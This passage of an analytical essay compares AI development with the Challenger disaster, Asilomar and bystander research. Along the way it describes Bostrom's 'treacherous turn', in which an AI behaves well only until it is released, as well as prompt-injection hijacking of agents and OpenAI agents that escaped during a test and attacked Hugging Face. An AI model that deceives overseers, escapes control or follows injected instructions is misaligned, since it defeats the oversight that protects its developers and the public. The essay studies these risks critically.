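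AI also poses a danger that rubber seals do not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined AI gradually taking over the operation of cars, robots and military vehicles. Occasionally one causes an accident, investigators blame its poor judgment, and developers fix the problem with a smarter system. People conclude from long experience that smarter AI is safer. When a project comes close to building something far more powerful, anyone who objects faces a history of false alarms, real improvements in reliability, large industries that depend on the technology, and the new system's perfect behavior in a sandbox.

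In Bostrom's story, the system behaves well because it understands that good behaviour will get it released. He called the moment when it no longer needs to behave the *treacherous turn*. An O-ring can't react to an inspection, so its record is at least a representative sample of how it performs. But if a system behaves well only while it is weak, a longer record makes people more confident without giving them any more information about what it will do later.

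Bostrom's forecast about warnings has come partly true. The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 arrived years late and had less effect than Clark expected, and people who give warnings lose credibility when that happens. But by late 2026 the leading developers were delaying models over safety, so the warnings had not lost all their force. Models had also misbehaved before they were good at hiding it, which gave people a chance to learn, one they mostly don't get in Bostrom's story. Accidents alone don't refute him, though, because his story includes them, and in it each repair makes people more confident.

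### Trusting what the model produces

In late 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products already on sale. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, is more about prompt injection and ordinary mistakes than any future superintelligence. He argues that a language model is an unreliable component, because it may not follow its instructions and a stranger may be able to redirect it, so software should check the model's output before acting on it. Instead, he says, companies let unchecked output trigger actions with real consequences, and as most of these actions turn out well, the companies reduce human oversight or skip it.

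Rehberger described the change as a series of "temporary" shortcuts, none reckless in itself, that become normal until people forget why the precautions existed. Agents had already wiped a company's live database and formatted hard drives. Developers were urging customers to use agents while warning them that an agent might be taken over. Rehberger thought companies were treating the lack of a successful attack as evidence of good security. Willison (2025), who had long warned about prompt injection, shared Rehberger's essay and asked whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack caused serious economic harm.

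A record without attacks is particularly weak evidence because attackers choose when to act. They have little reason to target an agent that can only summarise web pages, but more reason to target one with access to its owner's email and money, even if the defences are the same. Rehberger also pointed out that many products rely on a few models and that an attack on one system often works on others, so the first big successful attack could affect many companies at once.

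The essay gives examples of the drift but doesn't measure it, and some developers have better reasons for trusting their models than "it worked last time". Recent Claude models resisted prompt injection in tests by Trajectory Labs, and that evidence doesn't depend on attackers having stayed away. But the same tests found GPT-5.6 Sol much easier to redirect in Full Access mode, which OpenAI offered to customers anyway. Users supervising an agent are also prone to complacency about automation, which makes them less likely to catch what the developer missed.

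### Judging each release against the last

Developers also justify releases by their marginal risk, as OpenAI did with the full version of GPT-2. This means comparing a release only with what people can already get, so the total danger can rise without anyone approving the increase.

As a made-up example, suppose a developer releases a model only if it makes an attack at most 10% more dangerous than the best available model does. Each released model then becomes the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add the full 10%, all of them pass the test, but attacks end up about 2.6 times as dangerous as at the start. Two rivals taking turns can produce the same result, each comparing its new model only with the other's latest.

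The exploit-writing test that Mosk cites shows how much the comparison matters. Mythos Preview would add as few as 37 working exploits for someone who could already use GPT-5.5 freely, and up to 157 for someone with neither model. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them could determine whether a release looks acceptable.

Defenders of the standard argue that a decision should depend on what it changes. Withholding a model deprives everyone else of its benefits without protecting anyone from an attacker who can download an equivalent. A developer that ignored what was already available would have to withhold a model for repeating what is in any library. The standard also requires people who warn about a model to explain what an attacker could do with it that he couldn't do without it. And if a rival has published something dangerous, the baseline for comparison really has changed.

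This defence is convincing for one developer making one decision, and the comparison with NASA partly fails here. Accepting a damaged O-ring did nothing to make the next one safer, so NASA's new baseline was only a change in what its staff would accept. Publishing a model's weights changes what other people can obtain, so the next developer isn't deceiving itself when it includes those weights in its baseline.

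Each developer treats the others' releases as part of the baseline, and its own releases become part of theirs. All of them can reason correctly about their own decisions and still produce a total risk that none of them would have chosen. Marginal risk measures whether a particular release makes things worse, and by how much. Somebody still has to ask how much total risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by comparing a release with last month's models. A comparison with a fixed date would at least show how far the baseline had moved.

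The defence, like OpenAI's clause about rivals, is weaker for harm that models can cause by themselves than for misuse. It is also weaker when the existing model has safeguards and the new one doesn't, because the risk of misuse depends on what an attacker can actually get a model to do.

### Four mechanisms, and what they can't settle

Barkett and colleagues offer the fullest comparison between AI companies and organisations that drifted into disaster. They examine *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and argue that all four are at work in AI development.

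They call the first *production pressure*. Companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China, so a test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. As at NASA, the people who want to wait end up having to prove their case. The reported cut in OpenAI's testing time in 2025 fits this well. But companies don't always give in to the pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the day a rival released a new model.

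Developers then draw *false assurance from prior success*. When a model passes its tests and nothing bad follows, they take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues support this with examples of past AI systems that did well on standard tests but behaved in worrying ways the tests weren't designed to detect.

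*Structural secrecy* takes the same form as in Vaughan's account. At Three Mile Island, operators were used to handling small faults informally, and what they knew did not reach the people who could have acted on it. In AI companies, safety researchers and product managers work in different teams with different incentives. The paper's evidence for this comes partly from researchers who resigned and said their employers put products ahead of safety. People who leave in protest are not a representative sample, but they may know things outsiders don't.

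OpenAI's conduct before the attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks while the managers who could have acted did not understand it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing, much as NASA had patched its joints and kept flying. But OpenAI had weeks of warning signs rather than years, so confusion and haste may explain more of its conduct than a long record of success does.

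The fourth mechanism, the *erosion of independent oversight*, is clearest in Boeing's case. Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. AI developers likewise write the safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Barkett and colleagues consider this mechanism perhaps the most advanced of the four. Outsiders have less power over AI than they had over aircraft, but "erosion" is an odd word for it, because AI developers had hardly any independent oversight to lose and outside testing had grown by 2026.

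The whole comparison has a similar problem, because a practice can only deviate from a standard that exists. NASA's written design allowed no damage to the rings. AI developers had few written standards before 2023, and Barkett and colleagues observe that where no mature standard exists, common practice becomes the baseline. When OpenAI let WebGPT browse the web, it broke a rule that some safety researchers believed in but the company had never adopted. The comparison fits better where a developer relaxes its own promises, as in the revisions of safety frameworks.

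Some safety researchers doubt that drift leads to disaster, even in older industries. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Sidney Dekker, who argues that people depart from procedures about as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Investigators notice the departures only when they look back from a disaster. Written procedures never cover everything, and experienced workers often have to improvise to keep a system safe. Erik Hollnagel goes further and says that such changes are normally "a drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster, since all three ended in one.

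The paper also concedes that normalization of deviance becomes fully visible only after the disaster it is supposed to predict. Until then, the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of company policies are equally consistent with normalization and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. The paper proposes a partial test based on when and how policies change. Changes should follow new safety information if developers are learning, but follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive if they are normalizing deviance. The test is a good idea, but a single revision can follow both new safety information and a competitive event, and the company will naturally cite the safety information as its reason.

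Another limit Barkett and colleagues acknowledge is that AI developers are much more aware of these dangers than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. The developers employ large safety teams, and several warn the public about the risks of their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organisation stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

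NASA's later history supports them. After *Challenger*, NASA knew about the process as well as the faulty seal. It moved or retired the managers involved, reviewed its whole list of critical parts and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. But it never gave its new safety office the independent authority that the commission had called for, and other improvements did not last, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. Meanwhile, foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft. The design did not allow for that either, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan helped to investigate, and after the report came out, a woman at a NASA lunch told her in tears that she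 couldn't believe they had done this again.

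## When relaxing a precaution is justified

NASA lost two crews after relaxing its standards, but people can also be right to drop a precaution. A field that kept every rule it ever made would devote much of its attention to dangers that had turned out to be small. OpenAI has argued that it loosened its controls because it had learned something. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should rely less on restricting AI in the first place. An actual example comes from the 1970s, when biologists put strict rules on a new technique, investigated their fears and then relaxed the rules, and no disaster followed.

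### OpenAI's case for learning from use

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI says it no longer expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person), to arrive in one leap from systems that solved toy problems. Under that old forecast, people would learn little about AGI from using earlier systems, and could only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says it withheld GPT-2 for this reason, and calls the approach "outsized caution".

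OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, rather than a single leap. If that is right, people can learn how to make the next system safe by watching what the public does with the current one, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI thinks the two forecasts also explain why people who worked on AI safety disagreed about ChatGPT. Those who expected a leap thought its release was harmful, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

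OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the argument, because only real customers could have shown the company that it was guarding against the wrong abuses. The company's account of GPT-2 is weaker. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write its 2019 report on GPT-2's release, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the model's history "in a concerning way", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). His reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, was that releasing GPT-2 gradually was already a form of iterative deployment.

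The record supports Brundage. OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months and looked for misuse between releases, which a company can do without believing in a sudden leap. The post on OpenAI's website does say that the company "initially" didn't release GPT-2, but the version Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* lacks that word.

The lesson of GPT-2 depends on why OpenAI was careful in 2019. If the only reason was a mistaken theory, developers can discount similar worries today. But if OpenAI was running a test that had little downside and happened to give a reassuring result, the next developer with a new kind of model should run the test again.

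A more serious objection is that lessons from using one system carry over to its successor only if the two are similar. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Even when overall progress is steady, a single ability can jump, as exploit-writing did with Mythos Preview. People also can learn from a harm only if they notice the first cases and survive them. They notice and survive spam, but they might not survive the first biological attacks.

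OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it let some people use the model again. The company said this reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is a good argument for trying a model with a few people first, but it also shows that tests designed around earlier models can miss failures in a new kind of model. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the day before it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

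OpenAI's theory allows for restricting deployment. The company said earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The 2025 post lists alternatives such as limiting a model to trusted users, or keeping the AI private and releasing only the tools it develops. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities fit this policy. But the developer decides whether the balance has shifted, and has a financial incentive to decide that it hasn't.

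### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) without relying on what developers have learned. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

Phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone by email into giving up a password, is hard to prevent with safeguards in the model. The criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts, then to write that person a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no information that would distinguish marketing from fraud. Safeguards strict enough to stop the criminal would therefore also block honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

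Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights. The knowledge to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. If only a few models existed, a flaw in one would also affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on restriction would also be badly prepared when someone leaked a model.

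They recommend building *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Measures include early warning of new dangers, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software makers who want to use AI to find flaws in their own products. They think most such measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They admit that a few, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

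*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds a precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The transition was still rough, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall teenagers bringing down major shopping sites.

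The follow-up was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had objected that AI may become dangerous in many fields at once, through abilities that even its developers did not foresee. It is hard to build defences against a danger nobody has identified. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that even if AI's effects have arrived gradually so far, AI won't necessarily go on behaving like past technologies.

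Narayanan and Kapoor's own concessions are a stronger argument against loosening controls now. They call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and say that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. If the defences don't exist yet, their argument supports building them before lifting restrictions. They also accept that restricting access might help for a while, and Project Glasswing used its delay to repair software, so restricting access and building defences can work together.

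Events have also undermined Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about AI systems that misbehave on their own. They imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and wrote that if it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's agents did something comparable in 2026, and about eight weeks passed between the agents' first escape and an effective response. Those agents were taking a test, so Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that organisations won't trust such systems with important decisions, but they can't count on an immediate shutdown.

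### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson traced the controversy over it to 1971. He had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, while it wrote the rules for recombinant DNA research.

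Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called him to object. *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might infect people. Many researchers had little training in handling germs. Some sucked virus cultures into a tube to move them, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. Berg postponed the experiment.

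By 1973 other researchers had a reliable way to join DNA and had used it to combine antibiotic-resistance genes inside *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Nobody had shown that either was harmful. The pause was voluntary, and scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

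About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the paused research. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted *biological containment*, in which researchers use organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning the meeting agreed overwhelmingly to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the detailed recommendations. One was James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause and now wanted to end it without such elaborate restrictions.

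NIH's 1976 rules banned some experiments and gave the others a physical and a biological rating. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The biological rating ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

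NIH admitted that its rules were largely guesswork. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes NIH's concession in the guidelines that, without experiments, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". Fredrickson pointed out that the answers would have to come from the same experiments scientists had restricted.

Reassuring evidence began to arrive in June 1977, when experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease (Bernard Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983). NIH also tested the original fear directly by putting a tumour-causing gene from a mouse virus into bacteria and checking whether the bacteria gave animals tumours.

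The design of that test is open to criticism. A column in the environmental magazine Grist quotes the transcript of a 1976 planning meeting, which the historian Susan Wright found. The scientists chose weakened bacteria over ones likely to infect the animals, partly because they feared public controversy. One of them called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column, which is hostile to genetic engineering, adds that even the weakened bacteria caused tumours in some animals, but it gives no figures.

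Most researchers worked with weak strains, so testing one was a reasonable way to find out whether their work was dangerous. But the test couldn't show what a hardier organism would do, and people needed to know that before relaxing the rules for other organisms.

In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment required for most recombinant DNA experiments and exempted the ones it considered safest. It had published its proposals twice, held public hearings and explained which suggestions it had rejected. The new rules let anyone propose a revision, which NIH had to publish at least 30 days before an open meeting of its advisory committee. By then the committee included members with expertise in fields such as law and public attitudes. NIH then revised the rules about every three months, mostly to loosen them. By 1983, Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant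 clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

The order of events makes this a less clear example of learning than it appears. NIH adopted its formal programme of experiments on the risks in September 1979, nine months after the first major relaxation. In 1978 it seems to have relied heavily on expert judgement. Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that governments, companies and scientists settled the controversy by pursuing their interests, and that the technical problems remained unresolved. She cites a newspaper report from November 1976, before the Falmouth workshop, that the drug industry wanted the rules changed.

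Both accounts can be partly right. Commercial interests may explain why people pressed for looser rules, while the evidence about K-12 bears on whether looser rules were safe. LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that other industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. That timing fits either account, since these countries could all have been reading the same research or could all have been afraid of falling behind.

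The lack of any disaster since the pause does not show that it was foolish. Fredrickson thought people should judge Asilomar only by what was known at the time. Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, estimated that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. He thought the main fault of the 1976 rules was that they lacked a clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to change them could look like a violation.

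### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers share some of the biologists' circumstances. Katja Grace notes in her study of the Asilomar conference that recombinant DNA was then only a few years old and progressing quickly. But AI lacks several things that made the biologists' evidence useful.

The biologists kept using the same bacterium, so results about K-12 from 1977 still applied in 1982. AI developers have usually replaced a model by the time they have studied it for a year. Scientists could also weaken K-12 without making it useless, because it only had to survive and copy DNA in a flask. Customers, however, want an AI agent for what it can do outside the laboratory.

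The biologists mostly feared accidents. A bacterium doesn't look for a way out of its container, and it can't behave better during a test than afterwards. The evidence from K-12 also didn't rule out deliberate misuse, which is a large part of the worry about AI.

NIH could also enforce the rules, because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. It had no such power over private companies, and Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 without passing any. AI development today resembles the genetic engineering that NIH didn't control. OpenAI says it built revision into its safety framework so that its methods wouldn't become rigid. Rigidity was also Walters's complaint about the 1976 rules. But an AI company can revise its framework without proposing the changes in public or answering objections, as NIH had to.

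### Five questions to ask

These cases suggest five questions about any relaxed precaution.

1. **Was the feared harm stated in advance?** If nobody said what might go wrong, nobody can tell whether it did.
2. **Did anyone look for it?** Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found something.
3. **Was the system still the one the evidence came from?** Evidence about K-12 says little about a hardier germ, and evidence about one AI model may say little about its successor.
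4. **Could the step be undone?** A developer can act on weaker evidence if it can reverse the decision before much harm occurs.
5. **Did the change follow safety evidence or a rival's release?** A rival's release may be a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

The value of a search can be put in numbers. Suppose a search would detect a harm with probability $d$ if the harm existed, and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the harm exists by $1-d$. If OpenAI's monitoring of forums had an 80% chance of catching trolls who were misusing GPT-2, a clean result would cut the odds of such misuse to a fifth. If it had a 5% chance of catching a state agency, the same result would leave those odds at 95% of what they were. (Both percentages are invented.)

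The question about rivals comes from a test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for telling learning from normalization of deviance. They would examine successive versions of safety frameworks to see whether policy changes follow safety findings or competitive events. Learning should also make capability thresholds more precise or stricter, while normalization should loosen the wording and entrench clauses about competitors.

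The wording of OpenAI's April 2025 revision fits the second pattern, because its clause about rivals lets OpenAI change its own requirements in response to a competitor's conduct. The timing also fits, since DeepSeek had released its model in January.

But timing is weak evidence in such a busy industry. Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which releases a model every three months on average, at random times. The chance that at least one did so in the month before any given date is

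$$1 - e^{-4/3} \approx 0.74$$

Even a revision that had nothing to do with competition would follow a rival's release within a month about 74% of the time. Even if every competitive revision followed a release that closely, a release in the preceding month would raise the odds that a revision was competitive by only about a third.

Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 is harder to classify because Anthropic cited both safety information, such as ambiguous test results, and competition. Ambiguous test results would normally call for more caution, yet Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and made stricter commitments depend on its rivals. By Barkett and colleagues' standard, the revision is closer to normalization than to learning.

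The test has no category for a sound response to competition, such as a conditional promise that persuades a rival to wait. Both revisions may therefore have been reasonable, but they are not evidence that the original precaution was unnecessary.

The table applies all five questions to three precautions that people relaxed.

| Question | DNA rules, 1978 | Full release of GPT-2, 2019 | Web access for models, from 2021 |
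|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stated in advance? | Yes, with specific experiments named | Yes, four kinds of misuse | Partly; OpenAI named side effects and said the risk would grow |
| Did anyone look? | Yes, though the animal test used weakened bacteria | Yes for trolls, barely for state agencies | Partly; OpenAI judged WebGPT too weak to be dangerous, and testers later examined plugins |
| Same system? | Mostly, for work with K-12 | Nearly; the evidence came from smaller versions | No; developers kept connecting more capable models |
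| Reversible? | The rules were, but an escaped organism might not be | No, because the weights were public | Access was, but an agent's actions often aren't |
| Evidence or rivals? | Evidence, with commercial pressure | Both | Mostly demand for more useful products |

Relaxing the DNA rules was the best justified of these decisions, even allowing for Wright's objections. GPT-2's release could not be reversed and there was little evidence about state agencies, so the release would have been hard to justify if the model had been capable of serious harm. It was defensible because the full model added little to what people could already do.

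The case for relaxing precautions is weakest for web access, mainly because the system kept changing. OpenAI's judgement in 2021 was probably correct, but it was about a model that could search and follow links, so it couldn't justify giving later agents an inbox and a means of payment. Developers could instead decide about access separately for each model, much as NIH set containment for each kind of experiment. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar rule for releases, under which a developer needs positive evidence of safety before each new stage and can't proceed just because nothing has gone wrong.

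## How shared views of AI risk form and change

Barkett and colleagues' rule for releases would become a risk norm only if developers expected one another to follow it, and private agreement doesn't create that expectation. An employee who thinks a launch is too hasty, but hears nobody else object, may conclude that the others see no problem. If the others reason the same way, nobody objects, and the company acts as if no one were worried.

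The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that it can be hard to predict what a group will do from its members' private opinions. Suppose that 100 employees of an AI company would each sign a letter calling for slower development once enough colleagues had signed. The first employee needs no colleagues to sign beforehand, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first signs, then the second, and eventually all 100. Now suppose the second employee needs two colleagues instead of one. The first signs and nobody follows, even though the employees are almost exactly as worried as before.

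### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested how people respond to a possible danger when others are present. Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters piped smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, only 10% did. When three real participants sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

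If each person in a group of three had decided independently, with the same 75% chance of acting as someone alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$$

Somebody reported it in three groups out of eight, or 38%.

The samples were small. Only ten people sat with the actors, so the 10% is one person. Other experiments have found that people are less likely to act when others are present, but this doesn't always leave a victim worse off. The psychologist Daniel Stalder re-examined a 1981 review of research on bystanders and found that when bystanders could barely communicate, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Each bystander was less likely to act, but there were more of them. When bystanders could communicate fully, the size of the group made no difference to the victim's chances.

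The two main explanations for what happened in the smoke-filled room are that people may have been afraid but unwilling to show it, or that they may have seen calm faces around them and sincerely decided there was nothing to fear. Latané and Darley's view was closer to the second. Participants who stayed in the room tended to say that what they had seen probably wasn't smoke.

If employees at AI companies are hiding their fear, a survey or an open letter could reveal that they share it. But if their colleagues' calm has persuaded them that there is little to fear, there is no hidden agreement to reveal, and somebody has to change their minds about the danger.

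### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the first explanation. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm creates *common knowledge*: everyone has heard it, everyone knows that the others have heard it, and so on. This lets people walk out without looking foolish.

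Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no fire alarm. There might be many signs that it was close, but "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people concluded partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. They could discount any later achievement in the same way.

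Yudkowsky thought that experts' sense of difficulty was a poor guide to how far off a technology was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. At a conference on AI, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confident claims that AGI was distant had not come from any model of progress.

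Several prominent researchers had written that they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling hard, or when an AI impressed them in conversation. Yudkowsky replied that these things would happen only shortly before AGI arrived. He expected people to stay about as uncertain until then, so anyone who waited for such signs before worrying would wait too long.

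Grace (2021) doubted that even real fire alarms work like this. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as well, and the participants who sat with actors still stayed in the room. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in its restaurant, where some customers had apparently been reluctant to leave their meals. (Grace was unsure how well supported that explanation was.)

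She expected concern about AI to grow the way concern about other dangers does, as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few speak early and accept the embarrassment. Fear of looking foolish would slow that growth but not stop it. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that if alarms rarely occur naturally, people need to build one, and that slow growth in concern is not very reassuring if the danger grows faster.

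Yudkowsky predicted that no event would settle whether AGI was close. He also predicted that people would never collectively feel that it was safe to say AGI was close and that it was time to act. These predictions are worth testing separately.

### From extinction warnings to the Paris summit

Public worry about AI became much more respectable in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed millions of people what language models could do. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made the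 models possible. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

Six years after Yudkowsky's essay, anyone who feared extinction from AI could cite the heads of three leading developers in support. No AI accident had prompted this. Grace's account fits these events better than Yudkowsky's, because people had changed their minds, or at least what they were willing to say, well before they agreed that AGI was near.

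But the signatories had committed to very little. No leading developer stopped training models in response to the March letter, and a person could sign the one-sentence May statement without accepting any particular precaution. The companies' safety frameworks, which began to appear in September, were the closest thing to a shared rule that year.

Employees also found it hard to criticise their own companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about the dangers of AI, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

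By February 2025 governments had shifted their focus away from safety. France called the next big meeting, in Paris, the AI Action Summit and used it to announce investments. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that worrying about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

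Scientists were still warning about the risks. Bengio had chaired an international report on them, published less than two weeks before the summit. But the audience for these warnings had changed. The United States had a new government, DeepSeek had just shown that a Chinese company could come close to the leading American ones, and two years of heavy AI use had passed without a catastrophe. People who study near misses would see that absence as weak grounds for relaxing.

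The Paris summit fits poorly with Grace's account as well as Yudkowsky's. She described concern as ratcheting upwards, which implies that it doesn't fall back. But in 2025 it became somewhat embarrassing again for an official to dwell on catastrophe, even though the models were far more capable than in 2023.

### After the Hugging Face attack

Developers' views had begun to shift again before July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to two events: Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and its call on 4 June for a way to pause AI development worldwide, the first explicit call of this kind by a leading developer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

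A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the number soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that two of Anthropic's other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, also signed.

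Of the 1,134 people who signed the 2026 statement, 267 (24%) did so anonymously, compared with 46% of the much smaller group that signed the 2024 letter. Employees had apparently become less afraid to speak, but the demands were very different: the 2024 group criticized their employers' confidentiality agreements, while OpenAI endorsed the 2026 statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". For a statement that OpenAI endorsed, 267 anonymous signatures is quite a lot.

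Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for regulation, read nearly all the comments signatories had left. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said many of the commenters were terrified and many thought people were two years from losing control. Only 70 signatories had left a public comment, and those who did were probably more worried than the rest.

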